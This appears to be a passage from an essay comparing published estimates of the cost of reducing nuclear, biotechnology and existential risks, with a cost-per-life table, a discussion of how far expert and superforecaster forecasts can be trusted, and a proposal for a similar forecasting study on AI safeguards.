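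In *Health Security* in 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity over a century would remove 1% of the extinction risk from biotechnology. A survey of researchers gave them a median estimate of 2% for that risk, and their other methods gave far lower figures. Their programme would cost $2.5 billion a year, which is about 0.3 of a doubling if the world already spends $10 billion a year on the worst pandemics, for a tractability of 3% per doubling, or 1.8 doublings if it spends $1 billion, for a tractability of 0.6%. They chose 1% as a cautious assumption, so these figures are closer to lower bounds than to best guesses.

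Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that America could cut existential risk over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion. The interventions they list include better protective equipment, DNA screening and research on AI alignment. The 0.1 figure is their own judgement, not a survey result. A modest figure is enough for their argument that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the spending. That reduction would save about 330,000 American lives on average, at $1.2 million each, and American regulators typically accept costs of around $10 million per life saved.

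The last column shows each cost divided by the expected number of living people saved, assuming 10 million deaths for the nuclear rows and 8 billion for the others.

| Estimate | Risk | Cost per percentage point | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, crisis network | Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | $4 billion | $40,000 |
| Superforecasters, crisis network | Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | $42 billion | $420,000 |
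| Cotra | Existential catastrophe | $2 trillion | $25,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley | Existential catastrophe within a decade | $4 trillion | $50,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, with a 2% risk | Extinction through biotechnology this century | $12.5 trillion | $160,000 |

A percentage point of nuclear risk looks up to 3,000 times cheaper to remove than a point of extinction risk, but most of the gap disappears after adjusting for the size of the disaster. The remaining gap doesn't show that nuclear risk is easier to reduce, because the nuclear rows cover the first $500 million spent on one promising policy, while two of the others average over hundreds of billions of dollars, by which point the cheap projects would have run out. The table has no row for AI alone because the published estimates either cover several risks at once or start from pandemics.

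### How far to trust the forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast about 2045 until then, so Williams and colleagues asked each participant to predict the experts' median answer and ranked people by accuracy, a skill with some record of predicting accuracy on other questions. The median estimate of nuclear risk was 25% among the third of experts who guessed worst, 0.5% among the middle third and 2% among the best third. Part of this difference arises because people who think a war is likely tend to assume that others agree, which makes their guesses too high. Still, the headline figure of 5% depends a good deal on who happened to answer.

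The sample was mostly American and Western European, with very few people from Russia, China or Korea, whose governments would have to join the crisis network. The policies also leaned towards restraint, and some specialists believe that stronger arsenals would deter war better. Experts with more years in the field expected the policies to reduce risk by less.

Forecasters have erred in both directions on questions that could be checked. They thought AI would take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and they expected it to help novices in a real laboratory far more than it did. Estimates of what a safeguard would achieve depend on both AI's abilities and how much it helps people in practice. The forecasts are probably more useful for ranking policies within one survey than for estimating the size of their effects. Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of nuclear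 risk differed fivefold, yet both groups expected the crisis network to reduce it the most.

An AI version of the nuclear study would cost little. The 110 nuclear experts spent about 1,300 hours on theirs, worth roughly $200,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues used for a researcher's time. The AI study could ask about specific measures, such as outside evaluators or a compute limit, and give a dollar amount for each. Like the laboratory trial, it could also include some questions that can be checked within a year, to help readers judge whose forecasts to trust.
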